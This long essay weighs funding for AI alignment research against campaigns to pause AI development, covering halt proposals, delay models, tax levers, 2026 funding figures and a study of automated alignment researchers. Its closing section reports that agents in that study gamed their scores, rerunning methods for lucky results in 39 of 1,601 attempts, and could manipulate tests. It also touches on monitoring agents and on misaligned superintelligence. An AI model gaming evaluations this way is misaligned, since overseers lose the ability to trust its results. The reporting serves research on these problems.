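Opposition therefore helped hold back nuclear power in some countries but did not stop it everywhere. France still gets most of its electricity from reactors, and China is building more of them than any other country. Germany could burn coal and gas instead and remain rich. A government that gave up advanced AI might find no such substitute, so it would worry much more about countries that kept developing it.

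Air pollution from the coal that replaced nuclear power has also killed people, which suggests that fear of a technology can do harm. Cloning and nuclear power show, as Grace argues, that economic value does not make a technology inevitable. But neither involves a race between great powers for something that both think will decide their future, so they are weak evidence about whether the United States and China could stop together.

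### The halt that Yudkowsky and Soares want

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue for an international halt in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They warn that training may give a system goals nobody intended, much as evolution shaped people to seek calories and they invented sweeteners that have none. A superintelligence with such goals would use the world's resources for them, and people would die as a side effect. Engineers could not learn from this failure, as they do in other fields, because nobody would survive it.

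They therefore want every country to stop. Governments would keep the most advanced chips in monitored places, and owning more than about eight of the best chips of 2024 anywhere else would be illegal. Publishing research into more efficient ways of training AI would also be a crime. This is much stricter than the pause that safety advocates were debating a few years earlier. According to *Pause For Thought*, an account of that debate, the participants broadly agreed that a pause would ban only the largest models, such as those that took more computing power to train than GPT-4. Under that pause, governments would track high-performance chips and refuse to export them to countries that stayed outside the agreement.

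A halt also needs enforcement. Westover quotes Yudkowsky's earlier proposal that nuclear-armed allies accept "some risk of nuclear exchange" to prevent large training runs. Someone who thinks extinction is nearly certain without a halt can accept that risk, but for someone who puts the danger of extinction at 5 per cent, nuclear war might well be the greater danger.

Yudkowsky and Soares point to the Second World War to show that such an effort is possible. As Carlsmith retells it, the Allies mobilised 60 to 80 million people and spent about $6 trillion in today's money. The war shows how much governments can do when they are frightened enough. But the Allies were responding to invasions that everyone could see, and the fighting ended after six years. A halt to AI development would have to begin before the disaster and might have to last for decades.

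Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Soares is its president. For years the institute worked on the mathematical theory behind alignment. At the end of 2020 it reported that its main line of research had largely failed, and in January 2024 it announced that it would now put policy and public communication before research. Its leaders had concluded that alignment research was very unlikely to advance fast enough to prevent extinction unless governments suspended the most advanced AI work.

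The institute's failure is limited evidence about the rest of the field. The institute had a small staff and took a theoretical approach, while many researchers now experiment on trained systems. But it had worked on the problem longer than almost anyone, and a research organisation has little to gain from announcing that its research has failed.

### Over-regulation, restarting and the public

In her November 2026 post, Grace responded to objections from people who share her fear of AI. Many of them worry about regulating too much or in the wrong way. She thinks it is "way, way, way more important" to stop dangerous AI soon than to avoid stopping too much. Badly designed rules will often just slow development by accident, which she considers a small harm by comparison.

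This argument is persuasive for rules that cause delay. But bad rules can also fail to reduce the danger, for instance if they exempt military projects or if companies fill in forms instead of testing their systems. A legislature that has passed such a law may think it has dealt with the problem.

Others fear that a society that stopped developing AI would never start again. Grace compares them to a person on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames in case they never get warm again. If AI is as useful as its supporters believe, people will not forget about it.

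wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have*, takes the opposite view. Recent progress has depended on a huge rise in investment, which depends in turn on momentum and the mood of the markets. A pause would probably frighten investors away and leave only the slower, long-term improvement in chips. wolajacy thinks that never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction.

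Nuclear power gives this worry some support. American companies started very few reactors for decades, and when they built two more in Georgia, the project finished years late and billions of dollars over budget. Lost momentum can turn a short pause into a long one, which is a real drawback, but the companies did build the reactors, so the pause wasn't permanent. Software and written research would also survive a pause better than a construction crew's skills.

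Grace also doesn't think that involving ordinary people is very dangerous, and she disagrees with those who see the public as "a kind of wild and crazy god" that might do anything once it wakes up. 80,000 Hours' *Feel powerless about AI risk?* argues that the public could probably have a larger effect than the AI companies. Only a few thousand experts know how to pursue superintelligence, and they need machines that are made in a handful of factories and housed in enormous buildings at known addresses. The US government could stop the race with little difficulty if that were its top priority. Polls already show concern about AI, but most people do not yet rank it high enough for politicians to act.

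### What delay costs

A successful halt would also have victims. If superintelligence could cure most diseases, it might have saved people who would die during the delay. Nuclear war and engineered pandemics, which a safe superintelligence might have prevented, would still be possible.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom modelled this choice in 2026 from the point of view of people who are alive now. He assumed that safe superintelligence would greatly lengthen and improve their lives. Waiting makes AI more likely to be safe when it arrives, but some of these people die each year before they can benefit. According to Carlsmith, Bostrom finds that they should generally accept only a short delay, perhaps a few years at most, once developers have the most advanced systems they can make safe. This can hold even if the risk starts at 99 per cent, because the speed at which the risk falls matters most.

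A simplified version shows why. One more year of delay is worth it for people alive today if

fall in AI risk during the year > yearly chance of dying anyway × chance of surviving AI

About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75 per cent. If the risk from AI is 20 per cent, another year of delay would save more lives than it loses if it cuts that risk by more than about 0.6 percentage points. The first years of delay may easily achieve this, but later years may not, because researchers will already have solved the easier problems.

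Carlsmith applies the same reasoning to civilisation as a whole. He assumes a 0.1 per cent chance each year of some other catastrophe that would destroy humanity's future, or about 10 per cent over a century. He calculates that even if safe superintelligence would remove both this danger and ordinary death, delaying it is worthwhile if each year of delay cuts the AI risk by at least 0.1 percentage points, for someone who cares mainly about humanity's long-term future, or 1 percentage point, for someone who cares mainly about people alive today. He thinks a pause could easily achieve this for years, though perhaps not for decades.

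The table applies the simplified rule to four invented cases.

| AI risk at the start | How fast it falls | Best delay for people alive today | Best delay for humanity's future |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | By half each year | 4 years | 7 years |
| 99% | By half each year | 7 years | 9 years |
| 20% | By a tenth each year | 10 years | 29 years |
| 99% | By a tenth each year | 26 years | 44 years |

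If the risk halves every year, a starting risk of 99 per cent instead of 20 per cent lengthens the best delay by only two or three years. Slower progress can justify a much longer wait because plenty of risk remains to be removed, but waiting gains nothing if there is no progress at all.

Bostrom's model leaves out future generations, which Carlsmith considers a glaring moral omission. It may also be wrong about what living people want, since many would give up some chance of a longer life to protect their grandchildren. Carlsmith's calculation includes future generations but holds the other dangers constant. They could grow during a pause if existing AI makes biological weapons easier to build, or shrink if narrower AI systems help develop vaccines. Superintelligence might not remove these dangers, and could create new ones.

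Both models also assume that everyone obeys the pause and that it ends at the right moment. Carlsmith warns that a real pause could concentrate power in whoever enforces it, give authoritarian governments time to catch up, or provoke a backlash without making anyone safer. It could also end too late. Some advocates would keep it in place until there is a formal proof of safety or near-complete agreement among experts. Carlsmith objects that the other risks continue in the meantime, so at some point another year of waiting does more harm than good.

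Nobody has measured how fast a pause would reduce the risk, and the rate would depend heavily on what people did with the time. Some halts would also end experiments on alignment, as destroying all advanced chips would. Such a halt might lower the risk by less than 0.1 percentage points a year, in which case it would fail Carlsmith's test from the start.

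## The case for combining the two

Delaying AI development reduces risk only if someone uses the time to make AI safer, and to protect people, alignment research has to succeed before companies build the systems that need it. Many people who worry about AI therefore support both strategies and ask how to divide money and effort between them.

In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (November 2026), for example, Christiano argued that developers should probably slow down now, until they and governments have the security and rules they would need to stop later. He helped invent RLHF, and his main job is running the Alignment Research Center, which is preparing a theoretical backup plan in case today's alignment methods fail completely. He also sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he was speaking only for himself.

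### Carlsmith's three factors

Carlsmith argues in detail for combining the strategies, based on his three factors: safety progress, risk evaluation and capability restraint. Suppose a developer can control its current AI system and wants to build a more capable one. Good risk evaluation lets it find out whether its present methods would keep the new system safe. If they wouldn't, capability restraint means holding the new system back while researchers improve the methods, which is safety progress. Then the evaluators check again. The developer needs all three factors because without risk evaluation it doesn't know when to stop, without capability restraint it knows but carries on because its rivals do, and without safety progress it can never safely start again.

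Carlsmith thinks it is misleading to picture restraint as one long pause in which researchers solve alignment, after which the race resumes. He would prefer something like a responsible scaling policy, which ties each level of capability to particular safeguards. At every new level, a developer that met the conditions could proceed. Regulators could also change the conditions. If a secret project were catching up, for instance, waiting for near-certainty might be more dangerous than going ahead.

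Within one country, companies could still compete and keep their methods secret from each other. Each would submit its safety case to a regulator before taking a dangerous step. The regulator would not build AI, just as the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft without making any.

This is much harder between rival countries. To judge an American safety case, international inspectors might need to see exactly how the system works, and the United States would expect any Chinese inspector to report home. Countries would have to share fewer secrets under a rule that everyone simply stops. Carlsmith accepts that such a rule might be all that countries can manage at first, and that it could still be worth having.

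Some advocates of restraint would give up technical work and pursue only a ban. Carlsmith considers Yudkowsky and Soares close to this view because they would use a halt to make people more intelligent and leave alignment to them. He expects this to take more than a decade if it relies on changing human brains, because scientists would have to develop the technique, create the enhanced people and wait for them to do the research.

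He doubts that a halt would last that long, mainly because algorithms keep improving. He cites a 2024 estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If the leading developers stopped and a secret project with a tenth of their computing power kept improving its algorithms at that rate, it would need 3.3 halvings to catch up, which would take a little over two years. A project with a hundredth would need about four and a half years. Algorithmic progress would probably slow during a pause, but governments would find secret research much harder to detect than a secret data centre.

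If a halt can last only a few years, someone has to make progress on alignment in those years. Technical work could also matter if no halt ever happens, and its findings can help persuade governments that they need one. Carlsmith grants that someone sure that only a decades-long ban can save humanity should concentrate on the ban, but he doesn't think anyone should be that sure.

Carlsmith works at Anthropic, though he writes in a personal capacity. His conclusion that technical work should continue suits an AI company, so it deserves close scrutiny. But he also wants to make it illegal for companies like his employer to proceed without outside approval, which is much less in their interest.

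### The exchange between Herd and cousin_it

Carlsmith does not say how to divide the next million dollars. Seth Herd and a writer who uses the name cousin_it took up that question in an exchange published on 28 November. Herd researched cognitive psychology and neuroscience for more than two decades and now works on technical alignment. The two wrote statements in private and revised them in response to each other until both were ready to stop. They report that each convinced the other on many points, which had not happened in their previous debate.

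In the final statements, cousin_it says that activism to slow AI is undervalued and that some money should move towards it. Barlark's *Two Authors Debated Alignment Versus Slowdown and Then Agreed on Several Points* (2026), a summary that an AI system wrote for a satirical website, gives two of the reasons. AI companies move faster than society, and outsiders can make an industry safer without working on its technology. The example is Ralph Nader, who campaigned for safer cars in the 1960s.

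Nader's success also supports funding alignment research. He and his allies could demand seat belts because engineers had already developed them, but there is not yet a finished alignment method that campaigners could demand AI companies use.

Herd concludes that the answer depends on the project, because broad arguments for research or activism don't show whether a particular grant or campaign is any good. He includes simple mathematical models and a spreadsheet for readers' own estimates. His top priority is finding out whether alignment results from today's systems predict anything about superhuman ones, which people now mostly guess at. If today's results predict very little, much of the research is worth less than it appears, and slowing AI development becomes more attractive.

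The exchange also covers the possibility that some alignment work does harm by hiding evidence of misalignment, since people would be less afraid, and therefore less careful, if there were fewer alarming incidents. But it compares delaying the work until the incidents have happened, then doing it at the last minute, to playing chicken with the headlights off. According to Barlark, it also includes the view that, ideally, fewer than 5 per cent of the alignment staff at AI companies would resign publicly, and a larger share of capabilities staff.

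Both writers ended up in favour of working on both strategies and on better models for choosing between them. Their earlier drafts are private, so outsiders cannot see who gave way on what. They still differ in emphasis. cousin_it claims that activism in general gets too little money, while Herd wants to judge case by case. Both could be right, since a field can be short of money overall and still contain projects that should not be funded.

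### How each strategy can help the other

A safety requirement gives companies a reason to pay for alignment research. If a developer cannot sell a system until it passes certain tests, it loses revenue every month the system fails, so it will pay people to help the system pass. Car emissions rules are a precedent. In 1970 Congress told carmakers to cut the main pollutants from new cars by about 90 per cent within a few years. The companies said they couldn't, and the government postponed some deadlines, but by 1975 most new American cars had catalytic converters.

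An AI system's safety is harder to test than a car's exhaust, because the system's test results can improve without it becoming safer. A safety requirement therefore works better if someone without a product to sell pays for research into the tests.

Alignment research can in turn make safety requirements easier to accept. A legislator who believes a safety rule would end an industry will probably vote against it. If researchers have already found a method that meets the rule and adds only 2 per cent to the cost of a model, companies have less reason to oppose it, and those already using the method may want the law to impose the same cost on their rivals.

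Research and delay also multiply each other. Suppose 1,000 alignment researchers have five years before someone builds a dangerous system.

| | Researchers | Years | Researcher-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither strategy | 1,000 | 5 | 5,000 |
| Twice the researchers | 2,000 | 5 | 10,000 |
| Two years of delay | 1,000 | 7 | 7,000 |
| Both | 2,000 | 7 | 14,000 |

Funding research alone adds 5,000 researcher-years, and a pause alone adds 2,000. Together they add 9,000, because the extra researchers also work during the extra years. The real gain would be smaller, since doubling the number of researchers rarely doubles progress. But a government that started training researchers only after a pause began would waste much of the pause.

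The strategies can also weaken each other. Encouraging research results might persuade legislators that regulation is unnecessary, and hostile campaigning might drive careful people out of AI companies.

### The argument from environmental economics

Economists who study pollution have worked on a similar problem. *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2012) models an economy that can make goods with clean or dirty technology. Researchers work on whichever is more profitable. Dirty technology starts out ahead because earlier research was mostly on it, and that lead attracts still more research.

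In this economy, polluters don't pay for the damage they do, so they pollute too much. Inventors also don't receive the full value of their work, because later inventors build on it without paying them, so too few people start on clean technology while it is still behind. The best policy in the model is to tax the dirty technology and subsidise research on the clean one. A tax alone could redirect research, but it would have to be so high that it did needless harm to the economy. A subsidy alone would give polluters too little reason to cut back in the meantime. If the two technologies are close enough substitutes, both policies can be temporary, because clean technology eventually takes the lead and attracts researchers without help.

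Both problems exist in AI. A developer that releases a dangerous system collects the revenue, while everyone shares the risk. Rodriguez points out that a company that holds back loses customers, investors and researchers to its rivals, so none wants to slow down first. In 2025 OpenAI wrote in its safety framework that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable protections. A company that publishes an alignment method helps competitors that paid nothing for it, and work on capabilities has had more money and staff for years.

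The analogy is much weaker for the clean technology itself, because alignment does not replace advanced AI the way solar power replaces coal. Better solar panels make coal less attractive, but alignment is more like a scrubber, which removes sulphur from a coal plant's smoke. A cheap scrubber makes each plant cleaner, but it can also make coal worth burning for longer.

A closer match for solar power would be AI that does useful work without the dangerous combination of generality, autonomy and high capability. Carlsmith cites a 2025 proposal by Anthony Aguirre to build this kind of "tool AI" and give up on systems that have all three traits, but suspects that people would lose more of AI's benefits this way than supporters hope. Even so, anyone who takes the environmental model seriously has a reason to subsidise research on such tools as well as on alignment.

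AI also lacks an obvious thing to tax. Governments can measure tonnes of carbon dioxide, but they have no unit for measuring AI risk. They could tax the computing power used in training, although a careful developer would then pay the same as a reckless one.

A tax also lets anyone who is willing to pay go ahead. This is tolerable for a pollutant that does its damage gradually, because the government can raise the rate if people emit too much. But if a single AI system could cause a catastrophe, the government would not get a second chance to set the rate. Economists generally prefer a firm limit to a price when going slightly too far would be disastrous. The case for pairing a restriction with a subsidy therefore carries over to AI better than the case for making the restriction a tax.

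### Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future

Eyal and Arbel, in *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future*, propose a legal version of the combination. They are law professors at the University of Alabama, and their starting point is that AI companies keep the rewards from powerful models while the public bears the harm. They would rebuild the existing American tax credits for research around AI safety, with four parts:

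- credits for basic and applied research on AI safety
- credits for customers who buy safe AI products
- tax penalties for companies that don't comply, rising over time
- public safety research paid for with the money from the penalties

The credits and penalties might work better together. Suppose aligning a model properly would cost a developer $100 million and raise the model's earnings by $60 million.

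| Policy | Developer's gain from doing the work |
|---|---|
| None | −$40 million |
| 20% tax credit | −$20 million |
| $30 million penalty for not doing it | −$10 million |
| Both | +$10 million |

Either measure could work alone if it were large enough. But taxpayers would have to pay for a larger credit, and companies would fight harder against a larger penalty.

Eyal and Arbel use "safety" to mean more than alignment, including protecting people's dignity and resisting attacks on AI systems. Some of the credits would therefore go to work that has little to do with catastrophe. Officials would also have to define compliance before they could penalise anyone for failing to comply, and customers could not claim a credit until someone had certified which products were safe. If the penalties led companies to comply, revenue would fall, and public research would lose money unless the government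 funded it another way.

The plan restricts companies less than most opponents of AI development want. A developer could carry on if it met the standard or could afford the penalty. This may make the plan easier to pass, but it also means the plan could not replace a halt if one proved necessary.

### Whether "both" avoids the decision

"Both" is an easy answer, and critics can fairly complain that it doesn't help anyone decide what to do. The post *Should you increase AI alignment funding, or increase AI regulation?* grew out of a dispute over an open letter its writers had drafted to ask for alignment funding. A commenter objected that stopping dangerous AI was a better focus. The post replies that the two goals hardly conflict and that safety advocates can pursue both. It calls this answer "boring" and admits that it would not convince people who think a request for research money distracts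 from something far more important.

Lawmakers' attention is scarcer than money. A campaigner who gets 20 minutes with a senator may have time for only one request. Before the exchange, Herd had worried in *Seth Herd's Shortform* that the camps' messages would largely cancel out. If one expert tells the senator that only a complete halt can prevent extinction and another asks for research grants, she may conclude that the experts disagree and do nothing.

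It is also hard for one group to do both. A group that takes money from AI developers for research will sound less convincing when it calls for restrictions on them, and a group that calls them reckless may lose access to their models. Alexander fears a more serious conflict, in which campaigners ruin the fallback plan for a tiny improvement in the chance of a global pause. Some people, such as Casper, whom Shapira interviewed, want to halt research on aligning superintelligence and so oppose any funding for it.

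The usual economic reply is that money should move from one strategy to the other until the last dollar does equal good in both, which can produce an uneven split. Suppose campaigning does twice as much good as research for any given sum, and the good from each grows with the square root of spending, so that four times the money does twice the good. The best division is then 80 per cent for campaigning and 20 per cent for research. Research still gets a share because its first few projects do more good than the same money would do if added to the campaigning budget.

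A small donor who follows the rule will usually not split a gift. If campaigning currently gets less than its best share, the whole gift should go to campaigning. Donors and volunteers can therefore specialise while the field does both, and specialising avoids some of the conflicts over credibility.

The rule depends on diminishing returns, which politics doesn't always have. A bill with 49 votes out of 100 fails, so a campaign that gets half the money it needs may achieve nothing while one that gets all of it wins. In that case, an even split could be worse than backing either approach fully. Applying the rule also requires estimates of both marginal effects, and people disagree about those estimates.

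Limited attention is less of a problem if the two requests can be combined. A campaigner could ask the senator to forbid the next generation of AI until independent testers are satisfied, and to pay for the research needed to satisfy them. Carlsmith proposes something close to this. People who want AI development to end permanently could not make that request sincerely, and neither could those who oppose any legal limit.

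## Whether alignment research lacks money or time

Counting researcher-years treats ten people working for one year as equal to one person working for ten. Research rarely works like that, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others, and because several people will often chase the same idea. The forum post that called "both" a boring answer contains a rough formula that allows for this:

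progress = time × √researchers

Doubling the time available doubles progress, while doubling the number of researchers increases it only about 1.41 times. A delay that doubled the time available could also allow new people to train and join the field. If the number of researchers doubled as well, progress would be 2.83 times as great. To match that without a delay, funding would have to pay for eight times as many researchers.

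### Testing the formula

The square root is a guess. In a more general version, progress grows with the number of researchers raised to the power *a*. If *a* is 1, each new researcher adds as much as the last, and if *a* is 0, new researchers add nothing. Funding alone would have to multiply the number of researchers by 2^((1+*a*)/*a*) to match the effect of doubling both time and researchers.

| Value of *a* | Progress from twice the researchers | Researchers needed to match twice the time and twice the field |
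|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.23 times | 20 times as many |
| 0.5 | 1.41 times | 8 times as many |
| 0.8 | 1.74 times | 5 times as many |
| 1 | 2 times | 4 times as many |

Nobody has measured *a* for alignment research, and it probably varies with the type of research. Twenty teams can test twenty AI systems for deception at the same time, but a mathematical theory of alignment may depend on one person's insight.

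Funding has the advantage of being more certain. Suppose a donor could either double the number of researchers for sure or pay for a campaign that might double the time. If the campaign fails, progress stays at 1. The two options offer the same progress on average when

chance of success × 2.83 + chance of failure × 1 = 1.41

The campaign therefore needs a 23 per cent chance of success. But 2.83 is a high estimate, because it is calculated as if the extra researchers had been there from the start. If they join only once the extra time begins, progress is 2.41 times as great.

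Extra time may also be less productive if it comes early. A fuller version of the formula gives more weight to later periods, when researchers have more capable AI to study and work with. According to the post, regulation might slow AI mostly in the early years. The next table uses the square root and shows how much these details matter.

| What happens if the campaign succeeds | Progress | Chance of success needed |
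|---|---|---|
| Time doubles, and the field is twice as large throughout | 2.83 | 23% |
| Time doubles, and the field is twice as large in the extra time only | 2.41 | 29% |
| Time doubles, and the field does not grow | 2 | 41% |
| As above, but the extra time is half as productive | 1.5 | 83% |

Doubling the time would be an enormous political achievement, and most donors can only hope to contribute to a shorter delay. Suppose dangerous AI is five years away, the field spends $1 billion a year, and the number of researchers grows in proportion to spending. An extra $10 million a year would then increase the number of researchers by 1 per cent and progress by about 0.5 per cent. A one-month delay would increase progress by 1.7 per cent. So a campaign costing the same would do better than the research if it had more than a 30 per cent chance of delaying dangerous AI by one month, or more than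 a 5 per cent chance of delaying it by six months.

If dangerous AI were two years away, the campaign would need only a 12 per cent chance of winning a one-month delay, because each month would be a larger share of the time left. People who expect dangerous AI soon therefore have a stronger reason to prefer delay, if they think a campaign can work that fast.

### Why progress is not the same as survival

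The formula measures how much researchers learn, but not whether they learn enough. Suppose alignment works only once progress passes some threshold, and let 1 be the progress expected without any extra help. The following table compares doubling the number of researchers with running a campaign that has a 23 per cent chance of success. Average progress is the same in both cases.

| Progress needed | Chance of enough, with twice the researchers | Chance of enough, with the campaign |
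|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100% | 100% |
| 1.3 | 100% | 23% |
| 2 | 0% | 23% |
| 3 | 0% | 0% |

Funding research is much better if the problem is a little too hard for the field as it stands, but if it is about twice as hard as that, only the campaign offers any hope. This is one reason people who think alignment is extremely difficult, such as Yudkowsky and Soares, put so little value on research grants.

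Nobody knows the threshold, so a donor has to assign probabilities to many possible values. A simple assumption is that it is as likely to lie between 1 and 2 as between 2 and 4, or between 4 and 8. Each strategy's value then depends on how many times it doubles progress. Doubling the number of researchers achieves half a doubling, while a successful campaign that also doubles the field achieves one and a half. To match doubling the researchers, the campaign needs a 33 per cent chance of success instead of 23 per cent, and a 50 per cent chance if the field doesn't grow.

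Even enough progress in alignment research would not guarantee survival, because developers would have to use the findings and an aligned system could still help someone do terrible things. But delaying AI development protects people from a dangerous system for as long as the delay lasts, even if researchers learn nothing in the meantime.

### The price of time

The post's author thought money might be easier to get than time. He guessed that doubling the time would mean delaying AI companies by ten years, which would cost them about $5 trillion. He estimated that safety spending was then $0.1–0.2 billion a year, so eight times as much would be at most $1.6 billion a year. Over ten years, the increase would cost about $14 billion.

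A commenter agreed that time was far more expensive. The author replied that governments find it easier to give up future income than to spend money they already have, and that persuading them to spend $1 might be as hard as persuading them to accept $10 to $100 of future losses. On that basis, securing the delay would be as hard as securing $50–500 billion of spending, which is still much more than $14 billion.

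This comparison matters more to a government, which has to consider what its whole economy would lose, than to a donor. A donor would pay only for a campaign to persuade people who can impose the $5 trillion cost of delay on others, and that campaign might succeed with a few million dollars or fail with a billion.

### The money available in 2026

The post's estimate and Fox's upper limit of $400 million, from March 2025, are out of date because the field's largest funder has passed both on its own. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, including $352 million in August alone. Some of this pays for work other than alignment research, but the total is not far from the $1.6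 billion a year that, according to the post, might match a doubling of time.

Resolution's $160 million grant is the funder's largest for AI safety so far. $108 million is guaranteed, and the other $52 million depends on how well Resolution recruits and how much computing power it needs. The process took six weeks from the first conversation. Resolution will work on theory and experiments, because its founders doubt that the AI companies' experiments will give people good reason for confidence before someone trains a superintelligence. They admit that all their bets could fail.

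Other grants are also much larger than they used to be. Coefficient's staff recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks the progress of AI. Coefficient approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman to start an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. It approved the grant 12 days after first speaking to him.

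Far more money may be coming. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard 2026) reports that the market valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion when it listed its shares in November 2026. Its seven founders say they will give away 80 per cent of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price. The company also plans to put 5 per cent of its shares, or about $75 billion at that valuation, into a public benefit fund. Stan reported that Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient, expected AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if both Anthropic and OpenAI listed. Just 2.5 per cent of that would give alignment research another $1 billion a year.

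It may not get that much. These donors also care about global health, poverty and animals, and many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. The founders' pledges are "voluntary, revocable" (headline of Canelakes 2026), and their value depends on the share price. Before the listing, an estimate in *Twelve essays we liked on EA funding, SF fieldbuilding, and decision-relevant forecasting* valued them at $37.8 billion. Pollard reports that Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, thinks few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". The OpenAI Foundation promised $25 billion in October 2025, but that money is for curing diseases as well as protecting society from AI.

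Austin Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked how likely the leading AI companies were to lose about 80 per cent of their value within two years. One person replied with an estimate of 10 per cent from Anthropic's model Claude, and said their own guess would be higher. Such a crash would reduce the founders' pledge from $112 billion to about $22 billion. Chen suspects that much of other major funders' wealth also depends on AI, in which case the crash would hurt them too.

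But a crash could also give researchers more time, because AI companies would have less money to spend on more capable systems. If it halved the number of alignment researchers and doubled the time, the formula would give 1.41 times as much progress. Someone who replied to Chen made a similar point, that funding might be worth much less in that case. A donor worried about a crash should therefore worry most about one that cuts safety budgets without slowing AI down, for example because governments take over development.

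Budgets for opposing AI development are much smaller. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, for example, set out to raise $6 million at the end of 2025. Ten organisations each seeking that amount would together need about 6 per cent of what Coefficient expected to commit to AI safety in 2026. These budgets are also harder to add up, because many groups that campaign for a halt do other work too, and the large political funds that favour AI safety mostly want regulation.

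This gap is a good but not conclusive argument for giving the next dollar to opposition. Another $60 million would double the budget of those ten organisations but add only about 6 per cent to Coefficient's. However, opposition may be a small field because it has few good ways to use money, not just because donors have overlooked it. Leicht's warning that few groups in Washington can handle large donations suggests that this is at least partly true.

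### People, ideas and computing power

Coefficient says its own work is limited more by staff time than by money. It also thinks the field has more promising projects than people to carry them out. Hazell (2026) estimated in March, in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, that only 30 to 60 people in the world decided on AI safety grants. If grants totaled $1 billion a year, each person would have to direct $17 million to $33 million on average.

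*AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, an appeal for new staff at Coefficient, says nobody had sent good applications for many of the most important missing projects. Finding people to start those projects takes far more staff time per dollar than choosing among proposals, and Coefficient closed one of its open calls to make time for this. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* warns that much of the new money could take years to reach anyone.

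Most of this evidence comes from Coefficient or people connected with it, often while they were trying to recruit grantmakers. 80,000 Hours discloses that Coefficient is its main funder. Recruiters have a reason to describe jobs as urgent, but a funder has little reason to exaggerate how hard it is to spend its money well. Peter Favaloro, who made grants for technical research when Coefficient was called Open Philanthropy, had already written that his team was surprised by how few excellent projects were ready for funding.

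Smaller donors can still help when there is a shortage of grantmakers. Coefficient expects to keep rejecting many proposals, even good ones, so it can focus on its most important bets. A donor who knows a few researchers well can fund work that professional grantmakers never had time to examine.

More money can also raise salaries without adding many people. Resolution pays well above what universities and nonprofits usually offer, though it can't match the shares that leading AI companies give employees. If the field's budget doubles and average pay rises by 40 per cent, it can afford about 1.43 times as many researchers, and the formula gives 1.2 times the progress instead of 1.41. The formula assumes that all researchers are equally good, so higher pay may still be worthwhile if it attracts much better ones.

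Computing power is easier to buy than talent, so money helps more when researchers lack chips. Coefficient has encouraged the groups it funds to ask for larger computing budgets. Some companies give small amounts of computing directly. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offered up to $50,000 in credits per project for safety research on models that anyone can download. That could pay for a useful study of how safeguards survive further training, but not for training a model comparable to the most advanced ones. Resolution, which has $160 million, doesn't plan any large training runs either.

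In China, money is still the main shortage. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem* describes talented people in Beijing who want to work on AI safety full-time but can find almost no jobs in it. China's 539 billionaires hold $2.2 trillion, but its charity law puts charitable work under Communist Party leadership, and the rules make it hard to fund independent organisations. An extra dollar might therefore achieve more in China than in California if a donor could find a legal way to spend it there.

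A shortage of ideas is the hardest kind to judge. More staff will help if researchers know roughly what to try and lack only the time. But if nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, extra researchers may mostly produce better versions of methods that won't work. Resolution expresses hope that funding neglected theoretical approaches will produce new ideas, but money can't guarantee them.

### Automated alignment researchers

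AI agents might ease the shortage of people by doing alignment research themselves. In August 2026, researchers in a fellowship programme at Anthropic published the most detailed test of this so far, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner). They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the job of fixing ten kinds of bad behaviour in other AI models, including deception, flattery and obeying disguised harmful requests.

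For each problem, four agents first surveyed the published research. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each repeatedly proposed a way to train the model, described it in a short paper before seeing any results, and trained the model for about half an hour on a single chip. A separate program then tested the model, and the agents shared their results. Another copy of Opus 4.8 read the code beforehand and rejected any method that used the test questions or copied answers from a stronger model.

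The score measured how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect one the training had closed. According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap, depending on the problem. For deception they averaged 85 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for methods proposed by experienced human researchers. The best methods also worked on tests the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

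The comparison with people covered seven of the ten problems. Twenty-eight safety researchers, with an average of 2.5 years' experience, had up to eight hours each to write down ideas. The agents outperformed the best human idea for each problem after an average of 6.4 hours. But the researchers could not test and improve their ideas, whereas the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore don't consider the comparison fair, but they think agents could find promising methods for people to refine.

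The researchers also tried giving agents a human idea to start from, which made no clear difference. For these problems, at least, experienced people did not seem to know better than the agents which ideas to pursue. The agents weren't especially original, however. On the flattery problem, 98 per cent of their proposals used a technique already in the research literature.

An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the chips for training, while the human researchers received $150 an hour. Five agents working for 48 hours would cost $960, less than the $1,200 one researcher would receive for eight hours. This considerably changes what money can do, because a funder can buy more agents without waiting for people to train or change jobs.

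In a further test, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align an early version of Opus 4.8 that lacked most of its usual alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version closed 65 per cent of the gap, compared with 72 per cent for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. This is encouraging evidence that each generation of AI could help align the next, although Sonnet 5 was only slightly weaker than the model it was training.

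However, the small models became somewhat worse at following detailed instructions in all ten cases, and in five of them the score fell by roughly 10 to 12 points. Each fall was small enough to be due to chance, but the test could reliably detect only larger ones. The agents were also caught cheating in 39 of their 1,601 attempts, mostly by rerunning the same method to get a lucky score. None of those 39 attempts supplied a winning method. Chen and colleagues warn that an agent trying harder to get a high score might manipulate the tests themselves.

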